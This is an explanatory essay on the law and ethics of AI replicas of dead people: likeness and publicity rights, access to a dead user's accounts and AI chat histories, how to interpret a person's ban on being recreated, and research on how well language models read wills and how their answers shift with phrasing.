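Some other countries base their laws more on dignity or privacy than on commercial value. In 2025 the Danish government proposed a ban on publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, but it would not cover a private conversation with an imitation at home. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents bring a claim when somebody violates the dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. If there is no spouse, child or parent, other close relatives may do so. The dead person need not have been famous, but only the family can bring the claim, so if the family made the deadbot, there may be nobody who wants to.

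Canada has hardly any law on the subject. National Magazine describes a hypothetical widow who builds a replica of her husband from videos and voicemails so that their two small children can say goodnight to him. In most of the country, no law plainly forbids this. Under statutes in British Columbia, Saskatchewan, and Newfoundland and Labrador, the right to sue for invasion of privacy ends when a person dies, and the federal privacy statute exempts what people do for personal or domestic purposes. The court-made claim for misusing somebody's identity applies only to commercial use, and the widow isn't selling anything. Quebec's Civil Code once required the heirs' consent for the use of a dead person's image, but the legislature removed that requirement in 2002.

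### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no federal right of publicity, but the NO FAKES Act would create one for digital replicas. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the bill was reintroduced on May 20, 2026, after a discussion draft in 2023 and introductions in 2024 and 2025. The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual, "living or dead", the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, whether or not they ever made money from either.

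While alive, a person can't sell this right outright but can license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. At death it passes by will or, without one, under the ordinary rules of inheritance. The heirs hold it for ten years and can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, but only by showing that the voice or likeness was in authorized public use during the previous two years. The committee added that a commercially available recording counts as such use, which makes renewal easy for a singer's estate.

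The renewal rule works badly for people who refused any future use of their likeness. A family that honors a private person's wish never to appear in public again will have no public use to show, and the right will end after ten years. The bill works equally badly for people who died long ago, such as Pereira. Her family could register a claim only by showing that somebody had been using her voice or image publicly, with authorization, in the two years before the bill became law.

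Making an unauthorized replica available to the public would create liability. So would offering a product or service that is primarily designed or marketed to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, or that has little other commercial purpose. General-purpose voice cloning software would be safe under this test. A deadbot company that serves whoever signs up probably would be too, though a lawyer could try to argue that each order concerns an identified person. News, documentary, biography, satire and parody are exempt, within limits. Labeling a replica as AI-made would not be a defense. Individuals would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and an online service that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000.

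Much of the enforcement would rely on notices. A right holder or an authorized representative would tell a website that it is hosting an unauthorized replica, and the site would avoid liability by removing it as soon as feasible. The 2026 version lets the person who posted the material contest the removal with a counter-notice, but a notary must witness the signature. To use this procedure, the woman's sister would need to hold the right or have authority from whoever does, and having the letter wouldn't be enough.

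The bill would also override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025. The replica laws of California and Tennessee would therefore survive. New York amended its law eleven months after that date, so the state might have to fall back on its weaker original rule.

The committee cleared the bill on June 18, as Manfredi (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected because he thought it could cover satire and the AI images that Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. His worry has some basis, because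 although the bill exempts satire, a website that receives a notice has to judge quickly whether a clip qualifies, and the safe choice is to take it down. The Democratic sponsor, Chris Coons, replied that Congress had already held hearings and markups and that this was the "most baked" AI bill there was. Cruz's objection stopped only the shortcut, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

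### What the heirs can decide

None of these laws would have stopped the woman's partner. His chatbot only writes, and the replica rules in the three states and the federal bill require a voice or a visual likeness. Even if he added her cloned voice, he would be using it privately, and liability in Tennessee and under the federal bill depends on making a replica public. New York's rule would also require her to have been a professional performer.

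If the partner does something these laws cover, such as posting videos of a talking replica, and the woman was well known, whether he needs permission depends on her will. Many people leave a few specific gifts and then give "everything else" to their partner. New York law expressly includes the right of publicity in such a clause, so if her will has one, he could give himself permission for the replica that her letter forbids. Anyone who wants to forbid replicas should therefore check who gets the remainder of the estate, and leave the likeness rights separately to someone who shares the wish or to a trustee who has to follow it.

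Neither New York's section 50-f nor the text of the NO FAKES Act lets a person's refusal bind whoever inherits the right. California and Tennessee also leave the decision to successors. Legislators had reasons to do this, because someone living must hold the right in order to sue, and heirs can respond to offers and technologies the dead person never imagined. The rules also grew out of disputes in which the family and the dead star were presumably on the same side, against a company that hadn't paid. They work poorly when the family wants the replica and the dead person didn't.

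American law already has a model for a refusal that survives death. Under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which most states have adopted in its 2006 version, an adult can sign a refusal to donate organs, and unless the document allows otherwise, relatives cannot donate them after the person dies. A likeness statute could include a similar short clause barring anyone who inherits the right from authorizing a replica if the person signed a refusal and never revoked it. Heirs could still sue strangers who made one. The estates litigator in National Magazine wants something like this for Canada, a national register where people can refuse to be digitally recreated and have the refusal honored like a clause in a will.

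Private replicas are harder to control by law. A law against them would have to govern what a bereaved man does on his own phone, which few legislators would want to police, and in the United States he could claim that the First Amendment protects it. Even the litigator concedes that the law can do little inside a family, and advises people to tell their relatives what they want, aloud and in writing. The company is easier to regulate than the customer. It sells the service and keeps the uploaded messages, and a legislature could require it to ask whether the dead person left a refusal without policing what the partner does at home.

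## What happens to accounts and data after death

The partner already had the woman's text messages, but much of what she left behind is in accounts he can't open. Her email, photographs and phone backups are probably stored by Google, Apple or a similar company. Building a fuller deadbot requires that material, so rules on account access can prevent some replicas that likeness laws don't cover.

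### The three-tier rule

In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to look after another person's affairs, such as an executor. The commission drafts model laws for the states, and nearly all have adopted some form of this one. A 2014 version gave executors broad access by default, but technology companies opposed it and only Delaware passed it. The revision gives more weight to what the user chose.

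When an executor asks a provider for a dead user's data, the answer depends on three sources, in this order:

1. The provider's own online tool. If the user chose a setting about who may or may not receive the data, that choice prevails over a will, as long as the user could change it at any time.
2. A will, trust, power of attorney or "other record". This counts if the provider has no such tool or the user never used it.
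3. The terms of service. These apply if the user left no direction. If they don't mention executors, the act's default rules apply.

Under the default rules, an executor can get the user's stored photos and files, and a list of whom she wrote to and when, unless she prohibited it. But the executor can read the messages themselves only if she consented or a court orders it.

The woman's letter counts as an "other record" even though it isn't part of her will, because anything written on paper qualifies. But the act deals with disclosure, and she banned AI versions without mentioning who may have her data. If she had added "and nobody may have my emails", a provider that received the letter would have to follow that instruction. A provider that never saw the letter and released her emails in good faith would probably be immune from liability.

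Suppose instead that she opened Google's tool in 2019 and chose her partner to receive her email and photographs. In 2024, after reading about chatbots of the dead, she signs a new will that names her sister as executor and forbids Google to give anyone her emails. She has forgotten the old setting when she dies in 2026. The setting still prevails over the will because she used the tool and could have changed her choice at any time, so her partner gets the email. The latest will normally overrides earlier ones, but the drafters put the tool ahead of any will because they considered it the clearest sign of what a user wanted for those particular data. That is reasonable for a recent choice, but much less so for one the user has forgotten.

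If the dead woman had never opened Google's tool, her sister could have relied on the will. The will still governs the accounts with other companies, since the setting covers only Google. The act also lets an executor ask a provider to close an account, and because Google's tool waits at least three months before it releases anything, the sister might get the account closed first. But an executor who closes an account to defeat the dead woman's own setting may be breaching their duty as executor, and it isn't clear how a court would rule.

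One clause that could apply directly to deadbots bars executors and people named in an online tool from using their access to "impersonate the user". The drafters were probably thinking of someone who logs in and writes to friends as the dead person. A man who talks alone to a chatbot of his dead partner could argue that it doesn't impersonate her to anyone. An executor who gave her emails to a company for a public chatbot would find that harder to argue.

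In *When the Dead Text Back*, Peacock objects that the act leaves technology companies in control by default. Most Americans die without a will, so their families are left with the companies' terms of service, which hardly anyone reads. The act also doesn't require a company's tool to offer deletion. Peacock favors letting a fiduciary have a dead person's data deleted within twelve months. This would help a family that wants the data deleted, but it would do little for the woman if her executor is the partner who wants the chatbot.

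### Google, Facebook and Apple

Google's Inactive Account Manager takes effect after a period of inactivity that the user sets, from three to 18 months, so nobody has to report a death. Google counts sign-ins, Gmail use and use of an Android phone as activity, and it sends warnings before the period ends. If nobody responds, Google notifies up to ten people the user has chosen, who can download the kinds of data she selected for each of them. She can also have Google delete the account afterwards. The tool can therefore take effect while the user is in a coma, and it may never do so if her partner keeps using her phone after she dies.

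When somebody reports a user's death with proof, such as an obituary, Facebook turns the profile into a memorial. A legacy contact, a friend the user named in advance, can pin a post, change the profile picture and answer friend requests. If the user allowed it, the contact can also download a copy of the user's posts and photos, but not private messages. Users can choose instead to have Facebook delete the account when it learns of the death.

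Apple's Legacy Contact feature lets a user name up to five people who can access the account's data after the user's death, and Apple issues an access key for each. To get access, a contact sends Apple the key and the death certificate. Apple then makes the data available for three years before deleting it. The data includes photos, notes, device backups and any messages stored in iCloud, but not saved passwords or purchased films.

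None of these tools has a setting for AI use. A woman who names her partner on her iPhone so that he can keep the holiday photographs also gives him her messages with everyone else, because Apple doesn't let her share one without the other. He could then upload those messages to an AI service. Google does let users choose which types of data to share and write a note to each contact, which could include a request not to build a chatbot. Google delivers the note, but the contact can download the data without agreeing to the request. Both companies could easily add a question about AI, since these pages already collect names and permissions.

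Some people set up none of these tools and, as Flanagan and colleagues observe, hope that a trusted friend knows the right login. A partner who knows the account holder's passcode can bypass all three tiers, and the provider will usually mistake the partner for the account holder.

### The European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives living people rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, but it doesn't cover the dead. Recital 27, in its preamble, lets each member state make its own rules for dead people's data. Van Kempen and colleagues point to a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which defines a deepfake by its resemblance to "existing persons". The GDPR still protects living people who appear in a dead person's messages when a company handles those messages. It exempts what individuals do for purely personal reasons,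 which probably includes a bereaved partner using the messages at home.

Some countries have no special rules for the dead, while Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. France, Spain and Italy let people leave instructions.

**France.** A 2016 law, now article 85 of the French data protection act, lets a person leave directives about keeping, deleting and disclosing her personal data after her death. She can give specific directives to a particular company, which must obtain her specific consent, so a clause in its terms of service isn't enough. She can also write general directives covering all her data and deposit them with an organization certified by the CNIL, the French data regulator. She can name someone to carry out her directives, and if she doesn't, her heirs can ask companies to comply. Contract terms that take these rights away have no effect. If she leaves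 no directives, her heirs can still get the data they need to settle the estate, receive data that resemble family keepsakes, and have her accounts closed.

The law also provided for a single national register of general directives, but years later the government had still not issued the decree needed to set out the details, and no register appears to exist. A general directive can therefore be valid even though companies have nowhere to look it up. A woman in France would do better to write to each company separately, but she can't do this for a chatbot service that her partner chooses only after her death.

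Under Spain's 2018 data protection law, relatives, partners and heirs can ask a company for a dead person's data, or have the data corrected or deleted, unless the person expressly prohibited it. They can also decide whether a social media profile stays up, unless the person decided otherwise. Catalonia tried to set up its own register of digital wills, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2019 because the region had no power to create one.

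Italian law lets people exercise a dead person's data rights if they have an interest of their own, are acting to protect the dead person, or have family reasons that deserve protection. A person can forbid this for online services, but only through a specific written statement that reaches the company. The woman's letter would not meet this requirement while it stayed in a drawer. In 2021 a court in Milan ordered Apple to help the parents of a young chef recover his iCloud data after he died in a car crash. They wanted to make something in his memory, partly from his recipes, and the judge accepted this as a family reason. The court decided only whether they could have the data, but if they had wanted to build a chatbot that talked like him, the same reasoning might well have given them the material.

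### Whether heirs inherit an account

A dead person's letters pass to the heirs, and families have asked courts to treat online accounts the same way. The best-known European decision concerns a 15-year-old girl who died in 2012 after an underground train hit her in Berlin. Her parents wanted to know whether she had killed herself, partly because the train driver was claiming damages. Her mother had the password, but it no longer worked because Facebook had turned the account into a memorial. An appeals court sided with Facebook, reasoning that the secrecy of telecommunications protected the friends who had written to her.

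In July 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the parents. Under German law, heirs take over a dead person's contracts, and the judges found nothing in the contract with Facebook that was too personal to inherit. The girl's friends had sent their messages to an account, and there was always a risk that someone else would read them. Heirs may read paper letters and diaries, and the court saw no reason to treat digital ones differently. Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick holding a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court ruled that this was not enough and that the parents must be able to browse the account as their daughter had, but not post from it.

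The leading American case started earlier and gave the family less. LexPlug's *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc* recounts that John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in 2006, at 43, without a will or any instructions about his data. He had opened his Yahoo email account with his brother Robert four years before. Robert and their sister Marianne, who managed the estate, asked for the emails. Yahoo refused, citing its terms of service and the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts companies from disclosing messages they hold. In 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts decided that the siblings could consent to disclosure on John's behalf. The federal law therefore allowed Yahoo to release the emails but did not require it, and the court sent the dispute over the terms of service back to a lower court.

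The German judges found that the girl's contract had passed to her parents, so Facebook owed them what it had owed her. The Massachusetts judges instead considered whether an exception to a secrecy law applied. A family in Ajemian's position would also need a court order under the uniform act, because he never consented to anyone reading his mail.

The German rule gives more help to a family looking for an explanation but less protection to a dead person's secrets. It also gives heirs a complete archive they could use to build a deadbot. Neither the girl nor Ajemian had left an instruction, so neither court had to decide whether a clear refusal would have defeated the family's claim.

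### Conversations with AI assistants

Many people now tell AI assistants things they wouldn't put in an email, and the saved conversations are good material for a persona because they record how someone wrote and what worried them. Van Kempen and colleagues read the policies of several AI services and found no real protection for the data of dead users. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude generally removed chats within about 30 days of a user deleting them. Character.AI, where people make chatbots of real or invented characters, could keep some data for legal or safety reasons with no clear time limit. Replika, which sells AI companions, trained its models on users' messages.

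These policies rely on users to delete their own data. Saved ChatGPT conversations generally stay until their owner deletes them, so after a death they may stay indefinitely. OpenAI also uses consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out. In 2025 Anthropic began asking its users to choose whether it may train its models on their chats, which it stores for up to five years if they agree. With both companies, the user's choice remains in place after death.

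AI assistants have nothing as developed as Apple's Legacy Contact. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *In-Memoriam / Legacy Draft Access for Deceased Users*, a user asked for a way to leave chosen material to named people after a confirmed death, because many people use ChatGPT as a kind of diary. Google's Gemini is a partial exception. People use it through a Google account, so if a user sets Inactive Account Manager to delete the account, that should also delete her saved Gemini conversations, except any copies Google has separated from the account for human review.

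Families have mostly faced these questions in lawsuits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025, sued OpenAI after finding his ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company based its defense on a "full reading of his chat history", which it said showed that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

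A few weeks later, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Her son had killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the heirs alleged that OpenAI had refused to give them the full history. Unlike the Raines, they wanted the chats of the person who killed their relative. Together, the two cases show how much depends on the provider, which has the complete record and can use it in its own defense, while a family may have only what was left on a phone.

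The most recent ruling came on December 3, 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had tried to keep her chats sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chats released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. She noted that the request had been pending for more than a month and that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The public had strong reasons to see these logs, and few people will mind that nobody defended this user's privacy, but a dead user who harmed no one would also need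 someone to defend hers.

### Email or ordinary file

Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Lawyers disagree about whether it does. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law center, published an argument that the act requires a warrant before the government can obtain users' prompts and the model's replies. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for practicing lawyers, concludes that the act probably also protects chats from subpoenas in civil lawsuits. Corley's finding doesn't settle that question, since she ruled only that OpenAI had not made its case for keeping these documents sealed.

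The answer matters to every executor, because the uniform act borrows its definition of private messages from federal law:

- If the federal act covers chats with an AI assistant, the executor can read them only if the user consented or a court orders it, as with email.
- If it doesn't, the chats are ordinary digital files. By default the provider must give them to the executor who asks, unless the user prohibited it or the terms of service provide otherwise.

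If a woman's will doesn't mention her AI chats, they could therefore stay private or go to her partner. Until courts or legislatures settle this, anyone who cares which happens is safer adding a sentence about AI conversations to their will. Most people who wrote their wills before 2023 almost certainly didn't think of it.

### Deleting an account and removing its influence

Even if a provider deletes everything in a dead person's account, it may already have trained a model on that data. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, and deleting a chat afterwards doesn't change them back. An opt-out stops later training on the person's chats but doesn't undo earlier training. To remove the data's influence, the company would have to retrain the model without it or use approximate methods that researchers are still working on.

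OpenAI also accepts requests to keep information about a person out of ChatGPT's answers. This limits what users see but doesn't remove what the model has learned. Van Kempen and colleagues think that when a user dies, companies should remove both the user's data and its influence on the model, in a way outsiders can verify.

Deletion can take longer than a policy suggests. In 2025 a court order in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to keep chats that users had deleted, and the requirement took months to lift. An executor who received confirmation of a deletion during that time might not have known that a copy remained.

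How a deadbot was built determines what the provider has to delete to stop it from imitating the dead person. If it works from a short description and a searchable store of messages, deleting these leaves a general model that knows nothing particular about the person. If the builder trained a separate model on the person's writing, that model can go on imitating them after the messages are deleted, so the provider has to delete it too. This is simple enough, because nobody needs the model for anything else.

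The harder case is a service that uses its customers' uploads to improve the model behind all its chatbots. Even if the partner regretted what he did, closed his account and had the company erase everything within a month, her messages would still have helped to shape a product that strangers use, and nobody could pick out what they contributed.

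## How to read an instruction that did not foresee the technology

Someone has to decide what an instruction covers before a provider can act on it. The woman forbids an AI version of herself in her letter, but her partner might sincerely believe she meant only the talking videos that had upset her. The service he used may not have existed when she wrote the letter. Judges have dealt with the same difficulty in wills for centuries, and their methods help here even though few courts would enforce her letter as part of her will.

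### How courts read wills

Judges begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, and sometimes go no further. In *Re Rowland*, an English case from the early 1960s, a doctor had left his property to his wife, or to his own relatives if her death coincided with his. The couple vanished on a small ship in the Solomon Islands. Two of the three appeal judges held that deaths coincide only if they happen at the same moment, which nobody could prove. English law presumed that the wife, who was younger, had died last, so the property passed to her relatives. The third judge, Lord Denning, thought the doctor had obviously meant both of them dying in the same disaster.

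Some American courts have become more flexible. Irving Duke, a Californian, wrote a will by hand that left his money to his wife, and to two charities if the couple died "at the same moment". She died several years before him. In *Estate of Duke* (2015), the California Supreme Court allowed the charities to try to prove that he had wanted them to inherit whenever his wife could not. They needed clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a civil claim normally requires.

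Courts also look at the writer's circumstances. The entire will in *Thorn v Dickens* (1906) was "All for mother". The man had called his wife "mother", as fathers often did, and she inherited. English judges describe this as sitting in the writer's armchair and reading the words with the people and habits of that household in mind. For the woman's letter, the relevant evidence includes the videos that upset her, the date, and whatever she told friends at the time. It may also include her conversations with an AI assistant. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026), a guide for people planning their estates, reports a February 2026 federal ruling that material a person had produced with a public AI tool was not protected as a conversation with a lawyer would be. Relatives could use such records to attack a will, as the guide warns, but the records could equally show what the writer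 meant.

Sometimes an instruction is clear, but its writer did not foresee what later happened. In *Engle v. Siegel* (1977), a New Jersey couple and their children had died in a hotel fire. The husband's will provided for this by leaving half of his estate to his mother and half to his wife's mother, but his wife's mother had already died. New Jersey's highest court asked what he would probably have wanted if he had considered that. It decided that he meant both families to share, and gave his mother-in-law's half to her children.

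Two further doctrines apply when conditions change after the writer's death. One is cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", which lets a court redirect a charitable gift that can no longer serve its stated purpose. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery by the time *Jackson v. Phillips* was decided in 1867, so the Massachusetts court sent the money to an organization that educated freed slaves. But Georgia's courts refused to apply cy-près to a park that Senator Augustus Bacon had left to the city of Macon for white people only. The city could no longer lawfully exclude anyone else, but the courts found segregation essential to Bacon's plan, so the land went back to his heirs. The US Supreme Court let that result stand in *Evans v. Abney* (1970).

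Deviation lets a court change how a trust is carried out, but not its purpose. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer forbade his trustees to sell the shares in the company that published the New York *World*. By 1931 the paper was losing so much money that keeping the shares threatened the income he had meant for his family, and a New York court allowed the sale.

Deviation is a good model for instructions that order something. Suppose a man left instructions to keep his chatbot running for his grandchildren on a particular company's service, and the company closes. Moving the chatbot elsewhere changes only the means. But neither doctrine does much to loosen a ban on replicas, because people can always comply by doing nothing. The court set aside Pulitzer's ban because it was ruining something else he wanted, which a refusal to be imitated seldom does.

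### Three ways an AI system could read an instruction

An AI system that has an instruction and a request in front of it could decide whether one covers the other in three ways.

An AI system could read the instruction literally, asking whether people would ordinarily describe the request in the words used. This is the most predictable method, and the hardest for a relative with a stake in the outcome to twist. Its main fault is that the wording reflects the technology of its day. "AI" now covers the software that sharpens photographs on an ordinary phone, so a strict reader of a ban on AI might forbid things the writer did every day. The same reader would allow a human impressionist to call the family in the dead person's voice, since no AI is involved.

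It could go by the instruction's purpose, asking what the writer was trying to bring about or prevent. This works much better for new products. Its main fault is that few people state a purpose, so the reader has to supply one and choose how broadly to describe it. The woman may have wanted to avoid lifelike videos, words she never said, a company profiting from her, or a partner who never moved on. Each of these fits her sentence, but a private text chatbot would conflict with only some of them.

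An AI system could instead predict what the writer would say if told the new facts. This is substituted judgment, the standard medicine sets for surrogates, and the New Jersey court did something similar for the Siegels. The main problem is that nobody can check the answer. Relatives often guess wrong even about living patients, who can be asked. The prediction also depends on which facts the system includes. "Would she mind, now that many people do this?" may lead to a different answer than "Would she mind a company keeping her messages?"

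Prediction has a further problem when an AI system does it. The most direct method is to give a model the woman's messages and ask it to answer as she would, but that creates the imitation she may have forbidden in order to find out whether she forbade it. The system could instead ask for a third-person judgment about her, based on a few relevant facts. This largely avoids the circularity, though the answer is still a guess.

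### One instruction and five requests

Suppose a retired mountaineer wrote in 2021, "Do not bring me back with AI." A friend remembers that he wrote this just after the two of them had seen a dead singer perform as a hologram, and that he complained that the singer had never agreed to it. He had twice turned down offers for a film about his life. On expeditions he recorded cassettes for his children instead of writing home. In 2024 he discovered chatbots, enjoyed them, and had one write birthday verses to his daughter in his own style. He died in 2025, leaving two adult children and boxes of letters and diaries.

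For the purpose column in the table, assume that he objected to being made to say or do things he had never chosen.

| Request | By the words | By the purpose | By what he would say now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up an old recording | Allow: a clearer tape brings nobody back | Allow: he said all of it | Allow: he made the tapes for his family to hear |
| Search his letters | Allow: the software only finds pages | Allow: he wrote all of it | Allow: he kept them and hid nothing from his children |
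| Have a cloned voice read his letters aloud | Refuse: AI makes him speak again | Allow: the words are his own | Allow: he liked sending his family spoken messages |
| Build a chatbot for his children | Refuse: it imitates him in conversation | Refuse: it would invent his answers | Allow: he had fun with chatbots himself |
| Put his face on an actor in a film | Refuse: AI returns him to the screen | Refuse: he would appear in scenes he never chose | Refuse: he turned down two films |

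The three methods give the same answers for the recording, the letters and the film, so a system could settle those requests without having the right theory of interpretation. But each answer depends on the details of the request. Some audio software fills in a missing syllable by generating one, and a search tool may summarize the letters in the first person. Either feature would make the request more like the one for the cloned voice or the chatbot, so the system has to check what the product does and not rely on its name.

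The cloned voice is the hardest case to decide. Someone could argue from the instruction's wording that reading a letter aloud doesn't bring a person back any more than an audiobook does. The purpose column lists the voice as permitted because he wrote the sentences. But he never chose how to read them, and a synthetic voice has to put the emphasis somewhere, so a letter he wrote in anger could sound amused.

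The answer for the chatbot depends heavily on how his purpose is described. If he disliked the hologram because strangers would buy tickets, a private chatbot for two people wouldn't conflict with his purpose, and the purpose column would change from refuse to allow. The friend remembers one remark, and it fits both descriptions. A description can also be too broad. If he objected to anybody putting words in his mouth, his instruction would cover a stage play about his climbs, which involves no AI and which he probably never had in mind.

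The prediction in the last column looks weakest for the chatbot too. His enjoyment of a program that wrote verses under his supervision is some evidence that he had relaxed about AI, but poor evidence that he wanted a program to speak for him when he could no longer correct it. He also had a year to tear up the note and left it in place.

For a refusal, it therefore seems best to consider the words first, then the purpose, and last any prediction of what he would have wanted. Where the words plainly cover a request, as they do the chatbot, a guess that he would have changed his mind shouldn't override them. California's requirement of clear and convincing evidence is about the right standard for overriding them. Where the words are doubtful, as with the cloned voice, the purpose can help to settle their meaning. Prediction is more useful for permissions. If he had written "my children may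 use AI to remember me", someone would have to work out how far he meant to go, and the words alone would hardly help.

One could object that this favors refusal, and that a father's note about holograms is a bad reason to deny his children something he would have given them gladly. That is a real drawback. But what the instruction means is a separate question from whether the children's wishes can outweigh it, and mixing the two lets anyone who wants a replica find permission for it in the text.

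### Val Kilmer's earlier consent

Past consent is the most tempting evidence of what a dead person would have agreed to. The actor Val Kilmer lost much of his voice to throat cancer and its treatment. In 2021 he worked with the start-up Sonantic, which built him a synthetic voice from old recordings. He died in April 2025.

An AI re-creation of Val Kilmer will appear in *As Deep as the Grave*, a historical film. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reports that the producers had cast him years earlier as a Catholic priest, but he became too ill to film. His estate approved the re-creation, contributed materials and received payment, and the company expects to release the film in 2027. In *As deep as the grave* (2026), a report for the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, Sempere writes that Kilmer is on screen for nearly an hour of the three-hour film, rebuilt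 from archive footage, voice recordings and family material.

ElderLawAnswers reports that his family thinks he would have wanted to be in the film. It adds that the project builds on his authorized use of AI to reconstruct his voice for *Top Gun: Maverick*. That detail is doubtful because, according to other accounts, the scene used his real voice after digital cleaning, which would be the first request in the mountaineer's table, not the third. The Sonantic voice is better evidence that he accepted AI.

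But in 2021 he accepted a way to get back something that illness had taken from him. He was alive, he could listen to the result, and he could stop using it. The film adds his face and a performance, and he is now dead. Just as buying a hearing aid doesn't mean agreeing to let others decide what you hear, consenting to a synthetic voice doesn't by itself mean consenting to an hour of acting.

Kilmer's acceptance of the role is much stronger evidence. It concerned this film and this character, and only illness stopped him. The best objection is that an actor who takes a part agrees to play it with his own timing and expression, and here other people and their software made those choices. Kilmer might have accepted that to get the job finished, or he might have thought the acting was the point of the job. We can't tell which from his casting. The estate knew him and may well be right, although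 it was also being paid.

Kilmer seems to have left no refusal, so his family did not have to explain one away. Had he signed a note in 2024 forbidding digital performances, his consent to the 2021 voice would count for nothing against it, because the note would be later and people are allowed to change their minds. Behavior that comes after an instruction, like the mountaineer's use of chatbots, deserves some weight, but a person can enjoy a technology for one use and hate it for another. Past consent is a good guide only when the new request matches it in the ways the person probably cared about, such as whether they could check the result.

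### How well language models read wills

Researchers have tested whether software can do parts of this work, mostly with ordinary wills.

*Validity Assessment of Legal Will Statements as Natural Language Inference* (Kwak, Israelsen and colleagues, 2022) pairs statements from 23 Tennessee wills with a state law and a fact about the situation when the writer died. A statement might name an executor, for example, and the fact might be that this person had been to prison, which the researchers understood to disqualify an executor under Tennessee law. The model had to decide whether the law and the fact together supported the statement, refuted it or had no bearing on it.

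The best of eight models was right 96.9 percent of the time. Its score fell to 84.3 percent when the researchers counted a statement as understood only if the model got every version of it right, with the facts and laws that supported it as well as those that refuted it. When they withheld the facts and gave the model only the statement and the law, its strict score was 39.2 percent. Skill with the text does not make up for not knowing what has happened since the writer signed it, and a company that receives an upload usually knows very little about that.

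In a 2023 follow-up, *Information Extraction from Legal Wills*, Kwak's group asked GPT-4 to pick out the people, property and gifts in 45 wills from two states. GPT-4 did fairly well when the prompt included instructions and examples, though it could give different output for the same prompt.

Finding the relevant law is harder. In *A Framework to Retrieve Relevant Laws for Will Execution*, Islam, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the one statute that governs a statement in a will. Working from memory, GPT-5 was right 44 percent of the time for Tennessee and 66 percent for Idaho. When a search system first narrowed the state's code to 20 candidates, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 55 and 69 percent. Some of the answers counted as wrong were probably laws that also applied, since the researchers had marked only one correct answer for each case.

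All of these tasks have more definite answers than interpreting "Do not bring me back with AI." The closest thing to a test of prediction comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause that the parties had actually negotiated, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked readers to choose among four versions of what the parties had agreed. In the main experiment, which used three contracts, ordinary people were right 55 percent of the time and lawyers 59 percent. Six language models averaged 88 percent. Arbel and Hoffman suggest the method could be extended to wills and trusts.

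The details make this less promising for a letter about replicas. Models that saw only the contract's title still got 68 percent, so much of their success came from knowing what such deals usually contain. In a second set of 119 recent contracts, they recovered about 94 percent of the clauses that followed the usual legal or commercial pattern and about 60 percent of those that departed from it. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. A long contract also holds many clues to a missing clause, whereas the mountaineer wrote seven words. A model would have to rely on what people in general want, and its guess would be least reliable for someone with unusual views, such as a woman who hates talking videos and would have loved a chatbot.

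### The same question in different words

A court or provider that consults a model also has to choose how to word the question. Some judges already consult models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and that a judge in Washington, D.C., asked it whether leaving a dog in a hot car for an hour was harmful.

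Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how much language models' answers depend on the phrasing of the question. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation system damaged inside a car counts as a car accessory, and phrased each question nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the order of the options or asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings. Five of those came from GPT-4, the strongest model tested.

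Some of the nine versions would confuse people too, especially those that combine "disagree" with "not". Without the four most troublesome versions, the verdicts were unanimous about a third of the time. GPT-4's answers to the plain question matched the human majority on the same disputes only 83 percent of the time, even after the researchers tuned the cut-off between yes and no to fit the human data. They warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone who wants a particular result rewords the question until the model gives it. A bereaved partner might do this without noticing, by trying again after a no.

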